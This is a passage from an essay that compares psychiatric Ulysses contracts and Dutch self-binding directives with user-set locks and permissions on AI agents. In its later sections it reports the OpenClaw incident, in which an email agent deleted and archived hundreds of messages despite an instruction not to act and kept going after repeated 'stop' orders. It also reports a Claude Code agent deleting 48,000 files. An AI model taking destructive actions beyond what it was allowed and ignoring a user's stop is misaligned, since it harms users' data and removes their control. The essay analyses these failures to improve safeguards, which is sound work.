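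The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser criticised these contracts the same year in her article *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists*. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) count her among the critics who have warned that families or doctors could pressure the signer, that doctors could step in too early, and that the contract leaves no room for a change of mind.

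### The Dutch directive

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with specific legislation on self-binding directives, which it first allowed in 2008. Under the original rules, published in Staatsblad (2006), the patient and two psychiatrists signed the directive, which lasted a year and could be renewed. The Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care replaced those rules in January 2020.

Under the current law, anyone aged 16 or over who has capacity can write a directive together with the professional who treats them. An independent physician must assess their capacity at the time, according to a three-country comparison by Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023). The directive must describe the circumstances that call for involuntary treatment, the care the person wants, its maximum duration, and when it must stop. It must also include a period of validity and a contact person, according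 to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025).

The person who signs a Ulysses contract chooses what triggers it. One woman's directive calls for immediate admission and treatment with a named drug if she develops manic symptoms or reduces or stops her medication. A psychiatrist told van Melle and colleagues about a man who had set criteria he would meet before his illness reached the "serious disadvantage" that Dutch law otherwise requires for compulsory treatment. Without the directive, nobody could have treated him against his will at that stage.

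Once the trigger is met, a judge must still authorize the treatment and a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case before anyone is admitted to hospital. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, describe the preparation the ordinary court procedure requires. A public prosecutor appoints a medical director, who appoints an independent psychiatrist and a care manager. Their findings go back to the prosecutor before a judge sees the case.

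Authorization based on a directive can take more than four weeks, but a manic episode can develop in days. A nurse practitioner recalled a patient for whom everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once. The authorization should have come within three days but did not. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster procedure, in which the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

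To change or revoke the directive, the person must meet the same conditions as when they made it. They can therefore withdraw it while they are well, but not by refusing treatment in the crisis it describes. In Germany, by contrast, a signer can revoke a directive without formalities. The directives Germany recognises can bind doctors to a refusal but cannot order involuntary treatment on the signer's own terms. Gloeckler and colleagues find informal revocation sensible here because letting someone abandon a refusal and accept care carries little risk.

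According to Van Melle and colleagues, very few Dutch patients complete the directive, and compulsory care based on one is rare. Despite great effort, they found only seven patients who had a directive to interview. For comparison, Dwang in de zorg's *Wvggz in beeld* counts 15,239 care authorizations under the compulsory care law in 2022. Professionals often don't know about directives or lack the time to help write one. *Choosing to limit choice*, a 2012 article on the earlier Dutch rules, warned that too many detailed rules could threaten the patient empowerment they were meant to serve.

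### England's advance choice documents

England and Wales have no self-binding law, and the Mental Health Act 2025 does not create one. Section 44 of the Act defines an advance choice document as a statement, written while a person has capacity, of their decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or treatment at a time when they lack it. Health bodies must arrange information about these documents and, where they think it appropriate, help with writing one. They must consider the particular benefits of providing this information and help within a year of someone's discharge from hospital.

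NHS Providers explains that clinicians will have to "have regard" to the document and give a reason if they depart from it. A person could use one to ask for early admission, but doctors could decline, and the usual legal tests for detention would still apply.

These provisions were not yet in force in July 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*, and a few sections took effect in February, but not section 44. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gave no timetable for the remaining sections.

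### What people with bipolar disorder think

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied survey answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The survey, which the charity Bipolar UK sent them in late 2017, asked whether it was a good idea for someone to state that they want their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". 77% said yes, 13% were neutral and 10% said no.

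The researchers then analysed 565 written explanations. Of the 463 people in favour, 89% said illness distorts their thinking. Many described a clear change, and some said they became a different person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk. One supporter already gives staff permission to detain them if necessary, and wrote that "it gives back the power to me".

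Among the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Two-fifths thought their judgment while ill could still be valid. One person described being happy and productive when manic and much more destructive when depressed, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive covering both. That person might reasonably sign a directive for depression alone.

The response rate was only 5.61%, counting carers, and people interested in advance planning were probably more likely to answer. The question also began by stating that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea, and it did not mention force. But many respondents knew what force involves. Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had experienced formal detention, compared with 25% of opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, the original report on the survey, also links interest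 in self-binding to trust in mental health services, which suggests that people are readier to bind themselves when they trust those who would enforce the commitment.

### Whose refusal counts?

Critics fear that these directives will increase coercion. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish involuntary treatment, although it also supports people's right to plan ahead. Gergel and colleagues reply that some people use this right to plan involuntary treatment for themselves. The committee's position would protect people who object to such treatment but deny it to those who have asked for it.

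Defenders also argue that a directive can reduce the use of force. Dutch patients sometimes accept care voluntarily when someone reminds them what they wrote. A psychologist said one woman's hospital stay could double in length if her medication started late. These accounts come from 21 interviews, almost all with people who had written directives or worked with them, so they show that a directive can help but not how often it does.

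Deciding who judges capacity is harder. Scholten and colleagues define capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences, and hold that nobody may override a refusal made with capacity. But a directive is most useful at the first warning signs, when the person may still have capacity. If doctors wait until they are sure the person has lost capacity, they may lose the benefit of acting early.

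Gergel and colleagues find this less worrying because their respondents described such a marked change. Only 12 of the 565 raised doubts about whether capacity would definitely be impaired when doctors acted on the directive. However, nobody asked them about this directly, and the Dutch interviews suggest that the change can be hard to recognise. One woman's directive allows "a bit of excitement", and she finds it hard to say when excitement becomes hypomania, a milder form of mania. Another patient's sister reported that things were going badly. Staff had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong, but within weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

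Standing and Lawlor, in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, try to avoid a sharp threshold. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so someone competent enough to refuse treatment may still be less competent than when they signed. *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008) also considers enforcement against a competent refusal. Competence does come in degrees, but that alone would justify overriding too many decisions. Everyone thinks better on some days than others, and we don't usually let last week's clearer decision overrule today's adequate one. Standing and Lawlor's case is stronger for the group they have in mind, people with severe episodic illness who have relapsed before.

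Even if the person has lost capacity, one can ask why their earlier self should decide for them. The 77% cannot settle this, because people who answer a survey while well will naturally side with their well selves. But someone with bipolar disorder may have lived through several episodes and recovered each time, so they know what they are deciding about and can revise the directive if they regret it. Someone who signs a dementia directive, like Dworkin's Margo, can do neither. For bipolar disorder, an expiry date and a review after each episode therefore answer much of the objection, though they do little for a person who is resisting treatment now.

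### What auto-approval leaves in place

A user who switches on auto-approval agrees not to be asked about each action but keeps the right to object. Under a Ulysses contract, doctors can still ask the patient, but they can override a refusal. Auto-approval therefore doesn't justify an agent continuing after its user has typed "stop", because the user never agreed to have later objections ignored. Dutch law requires a capacity assessment and a judge's decision before anyone may ignore a patient's objections.

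Some possible agent settings are more like a Ulysses contract. Suppose someone who tends to overspend late at night gives a shopping agent a weekly cap of $200 and arranges for any increase to take effect only the next morning. If they tell the agent at midnight to buy a $350 coat, it won't. This is a locked prohibition, because the agent refuses an action that the user now approves. With a locked permission, the agent would go ahead even though the user now objects.

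Ulysses gave his crew both a locked restriction and a locked permission. They refused to release him when he told them to, and they tightened his ropes against his will. The psychiatric contract is mainly a locked permission, since it lets doctors treat a person who is saying no. The spending cap resembles that contract but is much easier to justify, because the shopper loses an option for a few hours and is not physically handled.

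Claude Code's hard denies are only partly locked, since the user can get around them by leaving auto mode. A rule locked by a company's administrator may bind an employee more tightly, but it is not self-binding because the employee did not choose it. Elster came to a similar view of constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he accepted that they often bind people other than their framers. The administrator's authority comes from the company's rights over its own systems, so justifying it doesn't require a theory about the employee's earlier self.

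### Is a tired user like a patient in crisis?

Psychiatric patients make Ulysses contracts because they expect their judgment to fail. Users who approve prompts for hours have some reason to expect the same, since Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands, and even fewer late in a session. Like a manic episode, fatigue is temporary and fairly predictable, and the person may not notice it. A user who has approved the deletion of a week's work at the end of a long day knows from experience what they are guarding against. On Standing and Lawlor's view of competence, a rule the user wrote while rested could deserve more weight than an approval they gave while tired, even if they were competent by any ordinary standard when they gave it.

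But most tired users have not lost capacity. If someone tells them "this will delete your colleague's branch", they can understand the sentence, weigh it and say no. They failed to pay attention, and a break or a clearer prompt may be enough to help, as Hossain and colleagues' approval screen suggests. A patient in severe mania may hear the risks explained and still be unable to weigh them. A company that treated its customers as incapable because they had clicked "allow" fifty times would also insult them and set a dangerous precedent.

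The case against the comparison with Ulysses contracts is stronger, but it doesn't rule out locks. Overriding a patient's refusal is serious partly because the patient means it. A user who approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it has hardly formed a view, so a lock the user set earlier overrides very little when it blocks the action. That earlier choice is enough to justify the lock, without a finding that the user is incapable.

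Fatigue also makes people approve things, and there is no evidence that it makes them object. Someone who interrupts a long run of approvals to type "stop" has probably just started paying attention. A tired user's "yes" may deserve less weight than usual, but their "stop" deserves at least as much, so fatigue can support a locked prohibition but not a locked permission.

### Choosing what to lock

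A locked permission would need some other justification. Suppose an employee writes a resignation letter on Sunday and fears losing their nerve. They tell an agent to send it at nine on Monday and to ignore any later request to stop. At 8:55 they type "don't send it". The agent should obey. Nothing suggests that the employee is less competent on Monday than on Sunday, and second thoughts about resigning are often good ones. Sending the letter is also irreversible, while an employee who was merely nervous can still send it on Tuesday.

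The psychiatric argument might apply if the same person had bipolar disorder and asked an agent to alert their sister when their spending suddenly rose, even if that person objected at the time. The user has a good reason to discount the later objection, and a delay could be harmful. But software would have to judge whether an episode had begun, and trained staff who met the patient in person have got this wrong. A locked permission like this should need more than a tick box on a settings page. It should need safeguards close to the Dutch ones, including a clinician's help in writing it and an independent person to check that the agreed signs are present.

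A locked prohibition with a precise trigger, such as a $200 spending cap, doesn't require anyone to judge the user's state of mind. A lock against "reckless spending" would bring back the problem of the woman whose directive allowed a bit of excitement. A user worried about fatigue could choose an equally precise rule, such as delaying all permanent deletions until the next day once they have answered fifty prompts.

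Locks can still do harm when something unexpected happens. If a cancelled flight leaves the shopper stranded at midnight, a cap meant for coats could stop the agent from booking a hotel. The English rule on unanticipated circumstances would favour lifting the cap, since the shopper would surely have made an exception if they had foreseen this. But the agent cannot simply take the shopper's word, because a shopper who wants the coat can also claim an emergency. The shopper could name a friend who can lift the cap at once, much as Dutch patients involve someone they trust. They could also keep a way to pay without the agent, which would protect them from being stranded but make the cap easier to evade.

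Lifting the lock permanently should require the same steps as setting it, as with the Dutch directive, and should happen outside the task that made the user want to lift it. For a spending cap, a delay until morning may be enough, and four weeks would be far too long.

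## An email agent that did not stop when told

Most people who use an agent have not locked anything and expect it to stop when they say so. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw several times to stop clearing out her inbox. It continued until she shut it down by hand. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps.

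### Three minutes in February

Yue had tried OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox before connecting it to her real one. She asked it to check the real inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced on Willison's weblog (2026), she explained that this inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

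A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows that limit, the program compacts it by replacing earlier text with a shorter summary, and the model loses anything the summary omits. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the emails pushed the session past the limit. The summary apparently kept the task of clearing out old mail but omitted the condition attached to it. Claude Code can lose a restriction such as "don't push" in the same way.

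The weeks of testing could not have revealed this problem if the small inbox never triggered compaction. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said the earlier success had made her overconfident.

Her screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. Meanwhile the agent issued commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all its processes, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

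TechBriefly (2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails. The agent wrote afterwards that it had trashed or archived "hundreds." Archived emails stay in the account, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a while, so headlines about a wiped inbox may overstate the permanent loss.

When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This reply is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction. The agent also wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. The file survives compaction, so the rule should help if the model had lost the instruction, but much less if the model still had it and acted against it.

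In either case, the emails' only protection was an instruction in a chat. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* opens with this incident as an example of an instruction that was not an enforced boundary. OpenClaw also has enforced prompts. If Yue had set it to ask before every command, the program would have held back each deletion, regardless of what the summary omitted.

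### The words that stop a run

After the incident, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her longer messages apparently didn't trigger it, so they reached the model as ordinary messages. Within days, release 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases and allowed punctuation after them, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but the match with her messages is unlikely to be a coincidence. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so any of her three orders would now stop a run.

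A stop phrase still has to be the whole message, because "stop sending me the weekly summary" may be an ordinary request. But after a mistaken stop, the user usually only has to restart the program, whereas a missed stop can lead to lost files. The program should therefore favour stopping when a message is ambiguous.

By default, any other message sent during a run only steers it, and takes effect when the program next calls the model, so a long command that is already running may finish first. Users can instead choose a setting in which a new message aborts the run and starts a new one. With that setting, Yue's question at 6:00 would probably have stopped the run.

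### What a stop leaves running

Revoking an agent's permission can mean stopping the current run, cancelling its stored permissions and account access, or undoing what it has done. A user who does one may wrongly assume the others have happened too.

Stopping a run can be complicated because the agent may have passed parts of the task to other agents. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in the chat where the work began aborts that session's work, clears its queue and cancels the agents working under it. If some of them don't stop, the user sees an error showing how many stopped and how many didn't. Commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running, and the user has to end them separately.

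Killing the program, as Yue did, may now be less final than typing "/stop". OpenClaw can resume unfinished sub-agents after a restart, even if someone killed the program abruptly, but it does not resume work that the user explicitly stopped. This is useful after a power cut, but someone who kills the program to stop an agent may also need to send a stop command before letting the agent continue.

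OpenClaw can cancel only the work it controls. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that if a user revokes consent partway through a task, an agent elsewhere may continue as if it still had consent. If OpenClaw has asked a courier company's agent to collect a parcel, for example, stopping OpenClaw doesn't cancel the collection. The user needs confirmation from the courier, or at least a list of the outside services that have already received instructions.

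### How long stored permissions last

A stopped agent usually keeps its permissions and can use them on the next task. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists three answers to a request to run a command: allow once, allow always and deny. "Allow always" creates lasting trust, while some other settings affect only the current session. Michael and Roesner found similar differences among commercial agents.

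| Permission | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| OpenClaw: "allow once" | One command |
| OpenClaw: change made with "/exec" | The current session |
| OpenClaw: "allow always" | Beyond the session |
| ChatGPT in chat mode: approval of an action | One action |
| Claude Cowork: access to a folder | That session, including when the user reopens it |

A new Cowork session starts without the old permissions, but the old session stays in the app's history, and reopening it restores the agent's access to a folder. A user who starts a new session might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that this access has ended.

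Lasting permissions can also cover more than the user intended. An example in OpenClaw's documentation adds a whole program to the list of allowed commands. If a user did the same for a mail program, the agent might be able to delete messages as freely as it searches them. Someone who clicked "allow always" during a search would then not see a prompt that could have let them stop a later deletion.

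An agent that reads email normally has a login or access token for the mail service, and removing a permission in OpenClaw does not cancel it. The user has to do that with the mail provider. Yue might have been able to stop the deletions this way from her phone, because the provider would then have rejected the agent's commands. But few people would think of their account settings while watching their emails disappear.

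### As easy to withdraw as to give

Article 7(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as giving consent. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. The organisation must tell people about the right to withdraw before they consent.

The article applies when an organisation relies on consent as its legal basis for processing personal data. It does not govern agent permissions in general, and would not normally cover a user's permission to restart a server or delete a code branch. But it is a useful standard for designing agents. Yue could give OpenClaw instructions by sending a message, but she had to run to another machine to stop it. Cowork also falls short of the standard, because a user can grant access to a folder within the app but can't revoke it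 there.

The rule about earlier processing also makes sense for agents. If a user lets an agent archive newsletters and changes their mind on Friday, the agent still had permission for what it archived on Thursday, even if the user now wants those newsletters back in the inbox. Similarly, a biobank may keep a finished analysis after a volunteer withdraws.

The same reasoning does not excuse the deletions in Yue's inbox. She had told the agent not to act until she approved, so her "stop" repeated a refusal rather than withdrawing consent. The agent had no more authority to trash emails before 6:01 than it did afterward.

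Article 7(3) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but it does not specify how quickly the processing must stop. A day's delay may do little harm with a mailing list, but a few seconds can be too long with an agent.

### When "stop" comes too late

ClawBeat's *'I broke something'* (2026) repeats a TechRadar headline about a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the headline is right, a user who took ten seconds to notice the problem and type "stop" would have lost almost 4,800 files.

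Yue at least saw what the agent was doing. Auto-approval exists largely to let people leave an agent to work alone, and someone who returns an hour later may find that it has already finished. The right to withdraw protects people only if they learn of an action in time to stop it or can reverse it afterwards.

In the old-branches example, the agent deletes several branches on the server with one command. If the command removes ten branches in two seconds and the user types "stop" after fifteen seconds, all ten are already gone and can be recovered only if copies exist.

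If colleagues have up-to-date copies of all ten branches on their own machines, they can upload them again. The deletion has wasted people's time, but the work survives. The user also has much longer to notice the mistake, perhaps weeks. But if a colleague's copy is from Monday and the deletion happened on Thursday, they may lose three days of work.

If a deleted branch existed only on the server and nobody had backed it up, the work is gone. Only a check before the command ran, such as a permission prompt, a deny rule or a classifier, could have prevented the loss.

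Before deleting the branches, the agent can often create the missing copy itself and save it where the user can find it. This takes little effort and lets the user recover the branches if they object late. It is a poor solution if the user wants to delete a branch because it contains a password, since the copy would contain the password too. The agent should therefore tell the user about the copy and let them delete it.

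Copies don't help when an agent discloses information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries somewhere else, but the first restaurant still has the address. The user can ask the restaurant to delete it, but the staff may still remember it.

For actions like these, a product can ask first or delay the action. Holding each outgoing email for a minute lets the user cancel it, but only if they are watching, so an email that could seriously harm someone should wait for approval.
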